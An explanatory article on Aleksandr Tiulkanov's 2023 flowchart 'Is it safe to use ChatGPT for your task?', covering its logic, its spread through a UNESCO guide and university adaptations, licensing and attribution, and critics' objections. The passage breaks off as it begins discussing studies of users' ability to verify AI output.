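# Aleksandr Tiulkanov's flowchart "Is it safe to use ChatGPT for your task?"

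## What does the flowchart say, and who made it?

"Is it safe to use ChatGPT for your task?" is a one-page flowchart by Aleksandr Tiulkanov, a lawyer who specialises in technology and data. He drew it in January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The user answers up to three yes-or-no questions: whether it matters if the output is true, whether they have the expertise to check it, and whether they will take responsibility for any missed errors. The answers lead to a verdict of "safe", "unsafe" or "possible". The flowchart has a Creative Commons licence (CC BY), so anyone may copy and adapt it with credit. Many universities did so after a UNESCO institute printed it in a guide for higher education in April 2023.

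Searches turned up neither Tiulkanov's original post nor any explanation he may have published with it. The wording and arrows described below therefore come from reproductions, mostly on university websites.

### ChatGPT in January 2023

The ChatGPT of that month ran on GPT-3.5, a large language model, which is a program that has learned from a great deal of text which words tend to follow which. An article published that February by the World Economic Forum (2023) explained that the program picks a likely next word, then another, until it stops. The resulting text is plausible, but whether it is true depends on how well the likely wording matches the facts. Munn, Magee and Arora, in *Truth Machines* (2023), studied InstructGPT, a close relative of ChatGPT, and traced its handling of truth to the data its makers collected, the model's design and the feedback people gave it, none of which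 involves looking up a statement at the moment of answering.

ChatGPT had no web search and its training data ended in 2021, but it could still give a fluent answer to a question about the previous month's news. The ethics paper *ChatGPT: More than a Weapon of Mass Deception* (2023) mentions the 2021 cutoff alongside ChatGPT's tendency to mix fact with fiction.

Researchers call the resulting errors hallucinations, which are false statements that a language model presents as fact. In early 2023, the NZ Herald reported that ChatGPT had named an economics article that does not exist and added that it was "considered a classic in the field of economic history". The economist David Smerdon offered a possible explanation. Heavily cited economics papers often have "theory" and "economic" in their titles, and "history" is a likely word after "a theory of economic". Douglass North, a Nobel laureate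 and much-cited economic historian, did write a book with Robert Thomas. Each part of the false reference was therefore plausible given the other parts.

Fluency makes such errors hard to spot because readers normally take style as a clue to knowledge. People who don't know a subject well tend to hedge or get the terms wrong. ChatGPT's false sentences had the same even tone as its true ones, and its invented references looked like real ones. A later review of the medical literature, *Advantages and Limitations of ChatGPT in Healthcare*, describes hallucinations as "believable but incorrect answers" and lists the program's inability to determine uncertainty among its limitations. Verification therefore means checking the output against a source other than ChatGPT, and asking ChatGPT whether it is sure does not count. The writer of the World Economic Forum article, who thought well of ChatGPT,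 could confirm a list of presidents' book titles only by searching for them on Google.

### The lawyer who drew it

Tiulkanov came to AI through commercial law. In a later interview on The Data Diva Talks Privacy Podcast, he said he began as a generalist, advising companies on transactions, negotiating them and sometimes litigating. In 2015 he took a second law degree, at the University of Edinburgh, on innovation, technology and the law. He knew of no regulation specific to AI at the time, though data protection law covered parts of the subject. He moved to Deloitte Legal as the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation, was approaching, and advised companies that were collecting data and using it to train models. He was a senior manager when he left Deloitte, according to the podcast page *Aleksandr Tiulkanov on AI Policy, Laws, Regulation, and What We Really Need*.

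He then moved into policy work, drafting and analysing proposed laws, and in 2021 he went to work for the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg. RegHorizon's speaker profile, *Aleksandr Tiulkanov*, lists him as the Council's special adviser on digital development. The Council was then preparing to negotiate a treaty on AI. Tiulkanov advised its secretariat on policy but says he took no part in the negotiations. He has since set up an AI governance consultancy with public and private clients, and he helps write the technical standards that will accompany the EU's AI Act.

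The closest Tiulkanov comes to commenting on the flowchart is a social media post from June 2025. In it he recalled advising people two and a half years earlier not to trust ChatGPT much and to "verify all outputs before using them", and he compared this with a recent, similar remark about trust by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The post does not mention the flowchart, but the advice dates from about the same time. It is stricter than the flowchart, which allows some output to be used without any check.

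### The boxes and the arrows

The fullest text version is on the Australian Catholic University's library website, where *AI basics* describes each branch for readers who cannot see the image. The first question is "Does it matter if the output is true?" Answering "no" leads straight to "Safe to use ChatGPT".

A "yes" leads to the expertise question: "Do you have expertise to verify that the output is accurate?" A "no" here leads to "Unsafe to use ChatGPT", while a "yes" leads to the responsibility question, whether the user is "able and willing to take full responsibility (legal, moral, etc.)" for "missed inaccuracies". A "no" to that question leads to the same "Unsafe" box. A "yes" leads to the remaining ending, "Possible to use ChatGPT", with an instruction to "verify each output word and sentence for accuracy and common sense".

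| Does truth matter? | Can the user verify? | Will the user take responsibility? | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | Safe |
| Yes | No | – | Unsafe |
| Yes | Yes | No | Unsafe |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible, on condition of verifying every word and sentence |

Other copies support this. The one from the library of Capilano University in Canada has the same title, questions and endings, though its text leaves out the arrows. *Ethics of using AI*, from Data7, a data science institute at the University of Arizona, rewords the questions but keeps the arrow to "unsafe" for users who refuse responsibility. A French adaptation, Université Laval's *Est-ce que je peux utiliser un robot conversationnel?*, has two endings where the user should not use a chatbot, as the branching requires.

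The endings "safe" and "possible" differ in strength. "Safe" applies only when the truth of the output doesn't matter. When it does matter, even the most favourable answers lead only to "possible", with an instruction to verify the output. Both adaptations lose this difference and omit the instruction. Data7's last "yes" leads to "Safe to use GPT", and Laval's two favourable endings have identical wording (you may use one). A student who follows either adaptation could conclude that expertise and good intentions make the output reliable, whereas in Tiulkanov's version they only qualify the student to start checking it.

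### The rule behind it

Put as a rule, the flowchart makes use acceptable if truth does not matter, or if the user can verify the output and accepts responsibility for whatever the verification misses. With T for "truth matters", E for "the user has the expertise" and R for "the user takes responsibility", use is acceptable exactly when

not T, or (E and R).

The "and" means that neither condition makes up for the lack of the other. A layperson who accepts full responsibility for errors still ends at "unsafe", and so does an expert who will not accept it. Swapping the order of the expertise and responsibility questions would not change any verdict. A mistake on the truth question has the worst consequences, because a user who decides too quickly that truth is unimportant skips both of the other questions and never sees the instruction to verify the output.

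The truth question sorts tasks by whether a hallucination could do any harm. Without it, the chart would class asking for a poem as unsafe for most people. The World Economic Forum article similarly treats complaints about ChatGPT's factual errors as beside the point, since people already have search engines for finding facts. The question also fits Tiulkanov's general outlook, at least as he later described it. Asked on the podcast for one wish, he said people should stop and consider whether a technology is the best one for their situation before turning to its particular risks.

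The expertise question concerns the user rather than the task. Other advice from 2023 also focused on the user, but differed on what counts as being able to check an answer. The educators Ethan and Lilach Mollick, quoted in *More than a Weapon of Mass Deception*, told users to treat any number or fact from ChatGPT as "wrong unless you either know the answer or can check with another source". *Ten quick tips for harnessing the power of ChatGPT in computational biology* recommends that programmers ask only for help with syntax that they have already studied and can understand, or at least test. A non-expert can verify something by consulting a second source or running a test. Tiulkanov's wording mentions only expertise, so taken literally it is the narrowest of the three. "Expertise" could be read broadly to include knowing where to look and how to tell a good source from a bad one, but the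 chart does not make clear whether this is intended.

The ability to verify the output is not enough, because the words "missed inaccuracies" imply that even a competent person who checks it will miss some errors. Someone must take responsibility for those errors. The healthcare review lists, among ChatGPT's limitations, that it cannot take responsibility for the content it generates, and *Ten quick tips* tells readers that "you will be responsible for the text, not OpenAI or ChatGPT".

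This question comes readily to a lawyer. Much of commercial practice consists of settling in advance who will pay if something turns out to be wrong, and a professional who signs a document is responsible for it no matter who wrote the first draft. "Able" and "willing" are separate tests, since a trainee may be willing to vouch for a memo but have no authority to do so. Peter Purgathofer, a computer scientist in Vienna who wrote about the flowchart within days of seeing it, took the question to mean that people should not use the excuse that an AI wrote the text. He agreed with that but objected to other things, including the word "safe".

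Tiulkanov later made a similar point about data protection, though he was discussing automated decisions rather than chatbots. The GDPR relaxes some of its requirements when a human takes part in a decision, but he stressed on the podcast that the human's part must be meaningful, and that someone who merely rubber-stamps the machine's output does not satisfy the law. The flowchart likewise requires one person to be both competent to disagree with the output and responsible for it.

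### Three ordinary tasks

The first example is a limerick for a friend's birthday. Nobody relies on a limerick for information, so the user answers "no" to the truth question and stops at "safe". If the limerick gives the friend's age, that detail might matter to the friend, and a cautious user could answer "yes" instead. But the user knows the age, can easily correct it and will hardly mind taking the blame for a mistake, so this path leads to "possible".

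Next, a parent with no medical training asks ChatGPT how much of a medicine to give a child. It matters whether the answer is true, but the parent cannot tell a right dose from a wrong one, and ChatGPT will state either with the same assurance. The healthcare review also reports misleading responses after slight changes in the wording of a question. The answer to the expertise question is therefore "no", and the parent ends at "unsafe" without reaching the question of responsibility, however willing they are to accept the consequences. Under the Mollicks' rule, the parent could check the dose against the leaflet in the box, but then the leaflet has supplied the answer and ChatGPT has added little. A pharmacist with the same question would pass the expertise question and might well end at "possible". The verdict depends on both the task and the user, so the chart cannot rate ChatGPT, or even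 a single answer from it, in isolation.

In the last task, a lawyer drafts a clause that limits a client's liability. Truth matters here, though in a looser sense than it does for a dose, because the clause can misstate the law, cite a provision that does not exist or use a term that the contract defines differently elsewhere. The lawyer can check for all of this and will answer to the client for the result, so all three answers are "yes" and the flowchart leads to "possible". The lawyer must then compare each defined term, cross-reference and citation with the contract and the statutes, so it may be quicker to write a short clause unaided. If the lawyer's firm forbids such use, or its insurer will not cover it, the lawyer is arguably not "able" to take full responsibility, and the result is "unsafe".

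A real lawyer soon qualified for "possible" but skipped the checking. Steven Schwartz had practised for three decades and had ample expertise to look cases up, yet he submitted a brief full of false citations that ChatGPT had produced. Welcome to the Jungle's *Is it safe to use ChatGPT at work yet?* (2023) reports that he told the judge, "I did not comprehend that ChatGPT could fabricate cases." The judge fined him and his legal partner $5,000.

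## How did it spread, and what did UNESCO do with it?

The earliest dated record of the flowchart is a blog post of 3 February 2023, in which Purgathofer wrote that it had crossed his desk "a couple of days ago". It had therefore reached Vienna within weeks of Tiulkanov drawing it, though Purgathofer did not say where he found it. He ended the post with his own modified version, which is the first known adaptation and appeared about two months before UNESCO printed the flowchart.

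No count of shares or views has surfaced, so it is unknown how many people saw the flowchart in those weeks. The case for calling it viral rests on how widely institutions reused it. At least ten universities in seven countries have shared it with students or staff, in English, French, German and Spanish. This is good evidence that it is popular with people who write guidance, but weaker evidence that many people read it, since a library page can go unvisited for years.

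### The UNESCO guide

Most of these universities took the flowchart from the UNESCO guide. IESALC, UNESCO's institute for higher education in Latin America and the Caribbean, based in Caracas, published the guide in April 2023. The Spanish edition is titled *ChatGPT e Inteligencia Artificial en la educación superior*. Emma Sabzalieva and Arianna Valentini (2023) wrote the guide. They based it on GPT-3.5, the latest free version of ChatGPT at the time, and advised readers to keep looking for newer information.

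The guide was for beginners and starts with how to open an account and where to type a question. IESALC had reason to think that many university staff needed this, since about 40% of the almost 1,300 participants in its 17 April webinar had never used ChatGPT, according to the World Education Blog's *ChatGPT, artificial intelligence and higher education* (2023). The guide then explains a little about AI, suggests uses in teaching, research and administration, and goes through the ethical problems. It ends with advice to institutions, which includes setting rules on when students may use ChatGPT, reviewing exams and auditing existing AI systems. IESALC later reused parts of the text in a longer handbook by Liu, Morales and colleagues, *Harnessing the era of artificial intelligence in higher education*.

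The flowchart appears as Figure 1 in a list of practical points about using ChatGPT, such as how to word a request and what to try when the result is not what the user expected. The last point is that ChatGPT cannot verify the information it provides or judge its own reliability. This is followed directly by an instruction to use the flowchart to find out when using ChatGPT may be safe. The flowchart's purpose here is to help users decide whether they can do the checking that ChatGPT can't.

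Sabzalieva and Valentini changed the figure's title from "Is it safe to use ChatGPT for your task?" to "When is it safe to use ChatGPT?" The new title drops the words "your task", although the verdict depends on the task and on the person doing it, and could lead a reader to expect a list of safe occasions. A footnote credits the flowchart to "Aleksandr Tiulkanov, AI and Data Policy Lawyer" and dates it January 2023. The acknowledgements also thank him, Priscila Gonsales and Mike Sharples for frameworks that inspired the guide and were developed further in it.

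Sabzalieva and Valentini discuss privacy, bias and academic integrity much later than the flowchart. In the Spanish edition, the flowchart is on page 6 and the chapter on ethical challenges starts on page 11, after the pages on types of AI and ways to use ChatGPT. A box on page 6 tells readers that they must give an email address, phone number, name and date of birth to open an account, but data protection isn't discussed until page 11. Someone who copies only Figure 1 into a slide will pass on a test of accuracy and responsibility without the other concerns that Sabzalieva and Valentini thought important enough for a chapter.

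Even the link between the flowchart and the point about verification is easily lost. In the Spanish edition, the designer placed the flowchart a page before the sentence that introduces it. That sentence ends in a colon and is followed by the heading of the next chapter.

### Copies in libraries and courses

The first dated copy in teaching is from June 2023, in Université Paris 1's *Summary of the UNESCO ChatGPT and Artificial Intelligence in higher education*, two sheets of course notes in English with some of the vocabulary explained in the margin. The first sheet has the flowchart next to a short passage on hallucinations. The second covers the ethical problems, including academic integrity, bias and privacy, and mentions Italy's decision to block ChatGPT that April. Together the sheets are a fair summary of the guide, but the first sheet alone leaves out the ethical problems, as does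 a copy of the flowchart alone.

*Ética*, from Universidad Miguel Hernández in south-eastern Spain, goes further in that direction. It is a single sheet with the flowchart, its credits and the heading "Ethics", so the only ethical issues it covers are accuracy and responsibility for errors. In the UNESCO guide, the flowchart is part of the instructions for use, and the ethics chapter covers other issues.

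Other universities restored some of the context. Tel Aviv University's *ChatGPT* page for doctoral students closely paraphrases the guide's statement that ChatGPT cannot verify its own information, then presents the flowchart and warns about unintentional plagiarism. The Australian Catholic University (ACU) library tells students to acknowledge any use of AI and to check facts by "cross-referencing with reliable sources", which also makes the expertise question less demanding. Capilano University introduces the flowchart with only two sentences, which warn that information from AI may be inaccurate and suggest using the flowchart to decide whether to use AI. Royal Roads University, also in Canada, warns that the flowchart does not cover all the risks and refers readers to the guide's pages on ethics.

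The flowchart reached lecturers as well as students. Ulrike Hanke, who trains university teachers, gave a session at the University of Bremen in January 2024. Her slides, *ChatGPT*, open with the title of UNESCO's figure, translated into German, and a reference to the guide.

### Who gets the credit, and under which licence

These copies differ in their attribution of the flowchart and their terms for reusing it. The table also includes two adaptations, the University of Regensburg's *The responsible Use of Generative AI* and a student poster by Universität Hamburg (2025).

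| Copy or adaptation | Credit | Licence or notice given with it |
|---|---|---|
| ACU | Tiulkanov | CC BY |
| Capilano University | Tiulkanov | CC BY |
| Tel Aviv University | Tiulkanov | CC BY-SA 3.0 IGO |
| Université Laval | Tiulkanov and UNESCO | CC BY 4.0 |
| Universidad Miguel Hernández | Tiulkanov and UNESCO | None |
| Royal Roads University | Tiulkanov and UNESCO | None |
| Université Paris 1 | UNESCO | None |
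| Data7 | UNESCO | CC BY 4.0, for the whole page |
| University of Regensburg | UNESCO | © UNESCO |
| Universität Hamburg | UNESCO | None |

CC BY lets anyone reuse the flowchart, and even sell it, as long as they give credit. The guide's English edition is under CC BY-SA 3.0 IGO. "SA", for "share alike", means that anyone who publishes an adaptation must use the same licence, and "IGO" marks a version for intergovernmental organisations such as UNESCO. The Spanish edition has a stricter licence, CC BY-NC-SA, which also prohibits commercial use, though the terms of use it links to appear to be those of the licence without that restriction.

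The confusion probably started with UNESCO's footnote, which gives Tiulkanov's name but omits his original title and licence. Anyone who found the flowchart in the guide would naturally assume that the guide's licence covered it. Tel Aviv seems to have done so, since its credit line repeats the footnote almost word for word. Both licences could be valid, one for Tiulkanov's own drawing and the other for UNESCO's version. The difference would matter to someone like a training company that wanted to sell a course. Under CC BY, the company could include the flowchart without asking permission, but if it had found the flowchart in the Spanish edition, it might conclude that it had to ask.

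ACU and Capilano give the original title and the CC BY licence, so their copies probably come from Tiulkanov's own version and not through the guide. Both also misspell his first name as "Aleksander", and much of their text description is identical, so either one library copied the other or both used the same source. ACU must have seen the UNESCO version too, because the heading above its copy is UNESCO's title.

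Four of the ten universities credit UNESCO and leave out Tiulkanov. Regensburg goes furthest, because its "© UNESCO" notice suggests that the institute owns a flowchart Tiulkanov had released for anyone to use. This may not be deliberate, since people often credit the publication they took a figure from, and the guide prints Tiulkanov's name in small type at the foot of the page.

### What changed at Laval

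Université Laval, a French-language university in Quebec, translated the flowchart and changed its title to "Can I use a chatbot?" The advice is therefore no longer tied to one product, which makes it more useful to people who use a competitor of ChatGPT. The university states in the credit line that it translated and adapted the original, but it does not list the changes.

Several of them affect the meaning. The expertise question becomes whether the user has "l'expertise ou la connaissance" (expertise or knowledge) to assess the accuracy of the content. This standard is easier to meet, since a second-year student who might hesitate to claim expertise in constitutional law will readily claim some knowledge of it.

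The responsibility question changes more. In the French version, the user need only be "prêt" (ready or willing) rather than "able and willing", and the word "full" is gone. In the original, "legal, moral, etc." describes the kinds of responsibility the user accepts, but in Laval's version it describes the failings ("manquements") the user might have to answer for. This makes the question broader, because a legal or moral failing could include a breach of confidentiality or copyright. But the French has no equivalent of the original phrase "missed inaccuracies", which implied that the user had already looked for errors.

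The most important change is that two endings were merged, and both now read "Vous pouvez en utiliser un" (you can use one). The user must still be able to assess the output, but no box includes an instruction to do so.

Suppose a law student wants a chatbot to summarise a judgment for a seminar. Accuracy matters, but the student knows the area and is willing to take responsibility for mistakes. Tiulkanov's flowchart would lead to "possible" and require the student to check the summary against the judgment, whereas Laval's would give the same approval as for a birthday limerick. Laval's wording is also ambiguous, because "vous pouvez" can mean "you may" as well as "you can". A student who reads it on a university's page could take it as permission to use a chatbot for an assignment, which is for the teacher to decide.

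Other adaptations show that these losses were avoidable. The Hamburg poster, which covers ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and the university's own chatbot, has three endings, "sicher", "möglich" and "unsicher" (safe, possible and unsafe). It simplifies the responsibility question in the opposite way from Laval. The question is whether the student can take responsibility ("Kann ich", can I), not whether they are willing to. Hamburg also added an opening question, whether the student wants to use AI for the task at all, with a note that doing without it may be better for someone who wants to master the subject. In a longer version of the chart in its student guide, Universität Hamburg warns that even a carefully chosen specialist tool cannot guarantee correct results.

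University of Regensburg staff turned the flowchart's three endings into three areas of use. In the first, which includes brainstorming and rough translations, people may use AI "uncritically", a franker word than "safe". The staff add in a footnote that an examiner or conference may still forbid it, which deals with the ambiguity in Laval's "vous pouvez". The second area covers uses such as summarising articles, provided users can check the results and answer for them. In the third, which includes grading essays without human review, people should not use AI. Regensburg also made data protection and copyright part of the decision, so uploading confidential material is unsuitable however well the user can check the output. Its version is more complete than Tiulkanov's flowchart but takes up several screens of text.

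### Why it travelled

That difference in length helps explain the flowchart's success. A lecturer can show the original on one slide, and a librarian can put it on a page with little added text, as Capilano did. Most of the UNESCO guide's recommendations, such as auditing a university's AI systems, are for institutions, while the flowchart was the part an individual could use immediately.

The licence removed another obstacle by letting people translate Tiulkanov's work without contacting him first. The variety of adaptations suggests that they also felt free to change it. He seems to have continued working this way. In April 2025 he published a short guide to three kinds of assessment under the EU's AI Act and offered its graphic as a high-resolution download.

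UNESCO's name gave universities a reason to trust a diagram by a lawyer few of their staff would have known. Seven of the ten in the table cite the organisation, which fits this explanation, although some may have found the flowchart in the guide. UNESCO's name cannot fully explain the flowchart's spread, since Purgathofer already had it in early February and the copies at ACU and Capilano seem to come from Tiulkanov's own version.

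The wording also helped the flowchart last. Its questions contain no technical terms and nothing specific to GPT-3.5, so a translator doesn't need to understand language models, and an editor can update it by replacing the word "ChatGPT". Hamburg was still printing the three questions on posters in December 2025, long after newer versions had replaced the ChatGPT that Tiulkanov wrote them for.

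## What do critics say it leaves out?

Purgathofer seems to be the only critic who published a full argument against the flowchart. In his post of 3 February 2023, he called it "overly simplified to the extent that it was dangerous". He objected to the word "safe", the truth question and the responsibility question, and complained that the flowchart leaves out everything except the text ChatGPT produces. Tiulkanov does not appear to have replied, though the flowchart's wording addresses some of these objections.

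### Private data and the word "safe"

The longest objection concerns what users type in. Purgathofer assumed that OpenAI, as a commercial company, would make money from the data it collected. He quoted Autumm Caines, a teacher who had read OpenAI's terms as letting the company use the data and share it with third parties or sell it. He also distrusted several people he counted among its founders, including Peter Thiel and Elon Musk. He expected users to confide in ChatGPT because people had confided in ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s chatbot. Some had asked Weizenbaum to leave the room while they talked to it. Purgathofer concluded that ChatGPT is "never safe".

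A company's terms are better evidence of how it handles data than its founder's reputation, which reveals little. Two weeks later, the law firm Linklaters read OpenAI's terms in much the same way in *ChatGPT – Seven rules of the road*. OpenAI did not commit to keeping users' questions confidential, and it reserved the right to use them for purposes such as improving its products.

Today the answer depends on the account. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, confirms that it trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out. According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, this default applies to the Free, Plus and Pro plans but not to the Business, Enterprise and Edu plans. So "never safe" is too strong for a university with an Edu plan, if OpenAI keeps its word. The LibreTexts textbook chapter *Don't trust AI with sensitive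 information; check the privacy policy* questions whether it does so on the opt-out. Purgathofer's guess about money has held up better. The newsletter Interrupted Thoughts complains that ChatGPT now carries paid advertising, though this doesn't prove that OpenAI keeps the detailed profiles of users he feared.

The best reply is that the flowchart is about relying on the output, which is the subject of all three questions. Purgathofer himself offered this as the "more benevolent" reading of "safe". On that reading, privacy is a separate topic, and the UNESCO guide treats it as one. But the flowchart's title doesn't limit "safe" to relying on the output. Someone who wants a comic poem about a colleague's divorce will decide that truth doesn't matter and arrive at "safe", even though the request tells a company about the divorce.

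### The Nick Cave song

Purgathofer also objected to the benevolent reading. He argued that the truth question treats every output as either true or false, which works for the height of the Eiffel Tower but not for a song that ChatGPT had written "in the style of Nick Cave", the Australian songwriter. A fan had sent the song to Cave, who replied in *Issue #218* of his letters to fans that "this song sucks" (Cave, 2023). Purgathofer thought the flowchart failed at its first question because the song is neither true nor false.

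The flowchart rates a song "safe", like the birthday limerick, because the only test applied to it is whether truth matters. Purgathofer was right that this result is not much help, since nobody complained about errors in the song. Cave objected that songs come out of suffering, and that a program which has "endured nothing" can only imitate them. He joked that one line, about having the fire of hell in his eyes, was "kind of true", but he still disliked the song.

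Linklaters gives a more worrying example than the bad song. When asked for a poem about great doctors that brought out the differences between men and women, ChatGPT described the women as "gentle and kind" and the men as "strong and sure". Few people would say that a poem has to be true, so the flowchart would pass this one as "safe" too, because its first question screens only for harm caused by errors.

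A smaller problem is that the word "true" doesn't suit much of what people ask ChatGPT to do. It would be odd to call a faithful translation or working code "true", so a literal-minded user might skip the checks. Later versions changed the word. Rouleau-Dick, Eriksson and colleagues (2023), in *Safe use of AI Tools in a university environment*, ask whether it matters if the output is "accurate/true", which covers translations. Universität Hamburg instead asks whether the result must be factually correct, which makes translations harder to place.

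### How full is "full responsibility"?

Purgathofer responded to the flowchart's question about responsibility by asking, "Is that even possible?" But he agreed that users should not blame the AI, and he extended that principle to authorship. He supported moves to ban naming AI as a co-author of scientific papers, and said that whoever uses the technology should count as the writer, as people already do when they use a spell-checker or a program that formats references.

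His doubt about the word "full" deserves more attention than he gave it. Linklaters noted that OpenAI's terms exclude any liability for the output, so users may have to answer for an error whether they agreed to or not. But the firm also advised businesses that pass ChatGPT's text on to others to limit their own liability by warning clearly about its limitations and adding disclaimers. A company that follows this advice is not willing to take full responsibility, so the flowchart would send it to "unsafe", even though it has warned its customers. Lawyers routinely divide responsibility this way, but the flowchart allows only "yes" or "no" as an answer.

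Moral responsibility is even harder to take. A person who publishes a false accusation can apologise and pay damages, but can't make everyone who read it forget it. If "able" meant able to put things right, hardly anyone could answer "yes" when a mistake would be serious. The flowchart would then be much stricter than Tiulkanov seems to have intended, since its last outcome is "possible".

### The workers in Kenya

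Purgathofer's last objection was on behalf of the people who, in his words, had "sanitized the training data" at the risk of their mental health. TIME magazine had broken the story two weeks earlier. According to the summary in BigDATAwire's *OpenAI Outsourced Data Labeling to Kenyan Workers* (2023), workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour, and the lowest paid took home between $1.32 and $1.44 after tax. They read and labelled descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder and torture so that OpenAI could build a content filter for ChatGPT, which is not quite the same as cleaning its training data. OpenAI began sending the tens of thousands of pieces of text in November 2021, according to an extract from TIME in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI and Sama hired underpaid Workers in Kenya to filter toxic content* (2023).

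This is a serious complaint about ChatGPT but a weak one about the flowchart. OpenAI's treatment of these workers is the same whatever the user's task, so a question about it could not help anyone tell one task from another. It is a reason for or against using ChatGPT at all, and fits naturally under Hamburg's opening question, whether to use AI. Next to the chart, Universität Hamburg's *Gute wissenschaftliche Praxis* lists six risks, two of which are of this general kind: the energy and water that large models consume, and the control that a few technology companies have over them. The other four, which are missed chances to learn, loss of skills, data security and discrimination, depend partly on the task.

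### Warnings and longer charts

Staff at Royal Roads University warned that the flowchart "isn't comprehensive" and asked ChatGPT to describe the risks. It listed inaccuracy, lack of ethical judgment, bias, privacy and unintended consequences. Of these, the flowchart deals directly with only inaccuracy. The staff also added more specific concerns, warning students against sharing original research results, details of research subjects, and culturally sensitive material such as Indigenous teachings, since nobody can remove such information once OpenAI has trained a model on it.

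A Linklaters lawyer writing for businesses at the time thought seven rules were necessary. The first, which nearly summarizes the flowchart, is to use ChatGPT only where it doesn't matter if the answer is right, or to have someone with enough expertise check it. Linklaters expected few business tasks to meet the first of those conditions. The other six rules cover confidentiality, reliance by third parties, intellectual property, bias, outsourcing and future regulation.

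Two universities include some of these extra concerns in their own charts. The version by Rouleau-Dick and colleagues at Åbo Akademi in Finland is credited as "adapted and expanded" from Tiulkanov's. The *Graduate Student AI Use Decision Tree* from the University of Windsor in Canada seems to have a separate origin, since its credits list a council on graduate studies, seven other universities and two AI models, but not Tiulkanov.

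| | Tiulkanov, January 2023 | Åbo Akademi, August 2023 | Windsor, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | – | – | From the supervisor, then under university and department policy |
| Type of task | Does truth matter? | Does accuracy or truth matter? No AI in grading or decision-making | Three lists: acceptable, use caution, stop |
| Data entered | – | Is it protected, and can the tool handle it lawfully? | Is it unpublished, confidential, copyrighted or personal? |
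| Checking | Can the user verify? | Can the user verify? | Will the user verify? |
| Responsibility | Able and willing? | Able and willing? | Stated as a fact |
| Disclosure | – | – | Will the user document and cite the AI? |

The Åbo Akademi chart keeps Tiulkanov's rule and adds a condition. With D for "the task involves protected data" and C for "the tool can handle that data lawfully", use is acceptable when

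(not D, or C) and (not T, or (E and R)).

Good answers on accuracy can't make up for a bad answer on data, or vice versa. The chart leaves open the use of protected data with some models because, according to its glossary, they run entirely on the user's computer and send nothing to an outside server.

Windsor's tree departs further from Tiulkanov's. It doesn't ask whether the output needs to be true, so even a student who only wants ideas for a title must promise to verify "every piece of the output". It also asks students whether they will check the output, but not whether they know enough to do so. A determined beginner could therefore pass Windsor's test and fail Tiulkanov's.

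### A fake review and a confidential file

Suppose a marketing intern is told to write ten customer reviews of a restaurant where the intern has never eaten. The reviews only need to be persuasive, so it doesn't matter to the intern whether they are true. The flowchart therefore leads to the answer "safe", even though the reviews harm both the customers who rely on them and the restaurant's honest competitors.

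A defender could reply that the question doesn't specify to whom the truth must matter. It matters to the diners, so the answer should be "yes". The intern would then pass the expertise question, since anyone who invents a meal knows that the account of it is false. They would more likely stop at the responsibility question, because people who post fake reviews seldom want to answer for them under their own names. This reading gives the right result, but an intern in a hurry probably won't think of it.

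Åbo Akademi's extra questions don't change the result here, because a made-up meal involves no protected data. Windsor's tree does rule out the reviews, because it lists "using AI for deception" as a reason to stop. That rule won't deter a practised fraudster, who has no reason to consult a decision tree, but it could help the intern, who may have thought of the reviews as ordinary advertising copy. It also gives an institution a written rule to cite afterwards.

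In the second case, an experienced lawyer pastes a client's confidential file into a personal ChatGPT account and asks for a summary. Accuracy matters, and the lawyer can check the summary and will answer for any mistakes, so the flowchart leads to "possible". The lawyer verifies every word, as the flowchart instructs, and the summary is perfect. But the harm was done when the lawyer pasted in the file. Linklaters warned that entering such a file may breach a duty of confidentiality. The client may also lose legal privilege, the right to keep certain communications with a lawyer out of court.

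The responsibility question doesn't help, because it applies to "missed inaccuracies" and there were none. Université Laval's wording covers legal and moral failings in general, so it might at least make the lawyer pause. A lawyer following either of the longer charts would have to stop. Under Windsor's, they would then look for a secure tool licensed by their institution, and under Åbo Akademi's, they could continue with a model that kept the file on their own computer.

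### What another question costs

Each added question makes users more likely to stop reading, and some are hard to answer. Rouleau-Dick and colleagues ask users to decide whether a tool complies with the GDPR, which far fewer people know than whether they understand a subject, something most people can tell. A note on their chart helps a little by ruling out publicly available models that retain data in a retrievable form, but users must still find out what a model retains.

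Adding questions can also rule out too much. A doctoral student who wants ChatGPT to correct the grammar in a thesis chapter needs a supervisor's approval under Windsor's tree, then has to check the policies. Grammar is on the "generally acceptable" list, but the chapter contains unpublished results, so at the next question the student has to stop unless the university offers a secure tool. This caution may be sensible for a chapter that describes a patentable invention. For most chapters it is a lot of procedure for correcting grammar, and students who find the answer excessive may stop consulting the tree. There appears to be no test of whether people make better decisions with the longer charts.

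In *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them*, the programmer Simon Willison argues that misleading users is the most direct harm these systems do, and that new users need to learn quickly not to trust them for facts. He thinks the blunt warning "ChatGPT will lie to you" teaches this better than a careful explanation of why "lie" is the wrong word. His argument supports Tiulkanov's focus on accuracy, but it doesn't justify the flowchart's "safe" ending, because people who take a crude permission too literally may do harm, while taking a crude warning too literally will make them more careful than they need to be.

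It would be easy to narrow the flowchart's claim that a use is "safe". Tel Aviv University does this in its introduction, which presents the flowchart as advice for when "the facts matter". But a copy of the image won't include the introduction, so it would be better to change the box itself from "safe" to "no need to check the facts", which is more accurate.

The flowchart still needs another question to cover confidential files. Windsor's list of four kinds of information is a good model, since users can compare it with what they are about to paste without knowing any law. Finding out what the company does with the data needn't take long either. Caines encouraged the LibreTexts writer to look at AI systems' privacy policies, and the chapter reports that skimming one usually took less than a minute.

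## Can users verify AI output as the flowchart asks?

The flowchart leaves users to judge their own competence. This works only if people know whether they can check an answer, and if those who can check it do so. Studies and court records from 2025 and 2026 cast doubt on both assumptions. None of the studies tested the flowchart itself, so people may treat chatbots differently with Tiulkanov's questions in front of them.

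### Confidence and accuracy

Most users think they can judge a chatbot's answers. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least once a month. About 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could evaluate the accuracy of its answers, and 45% were quite or extremely confident.

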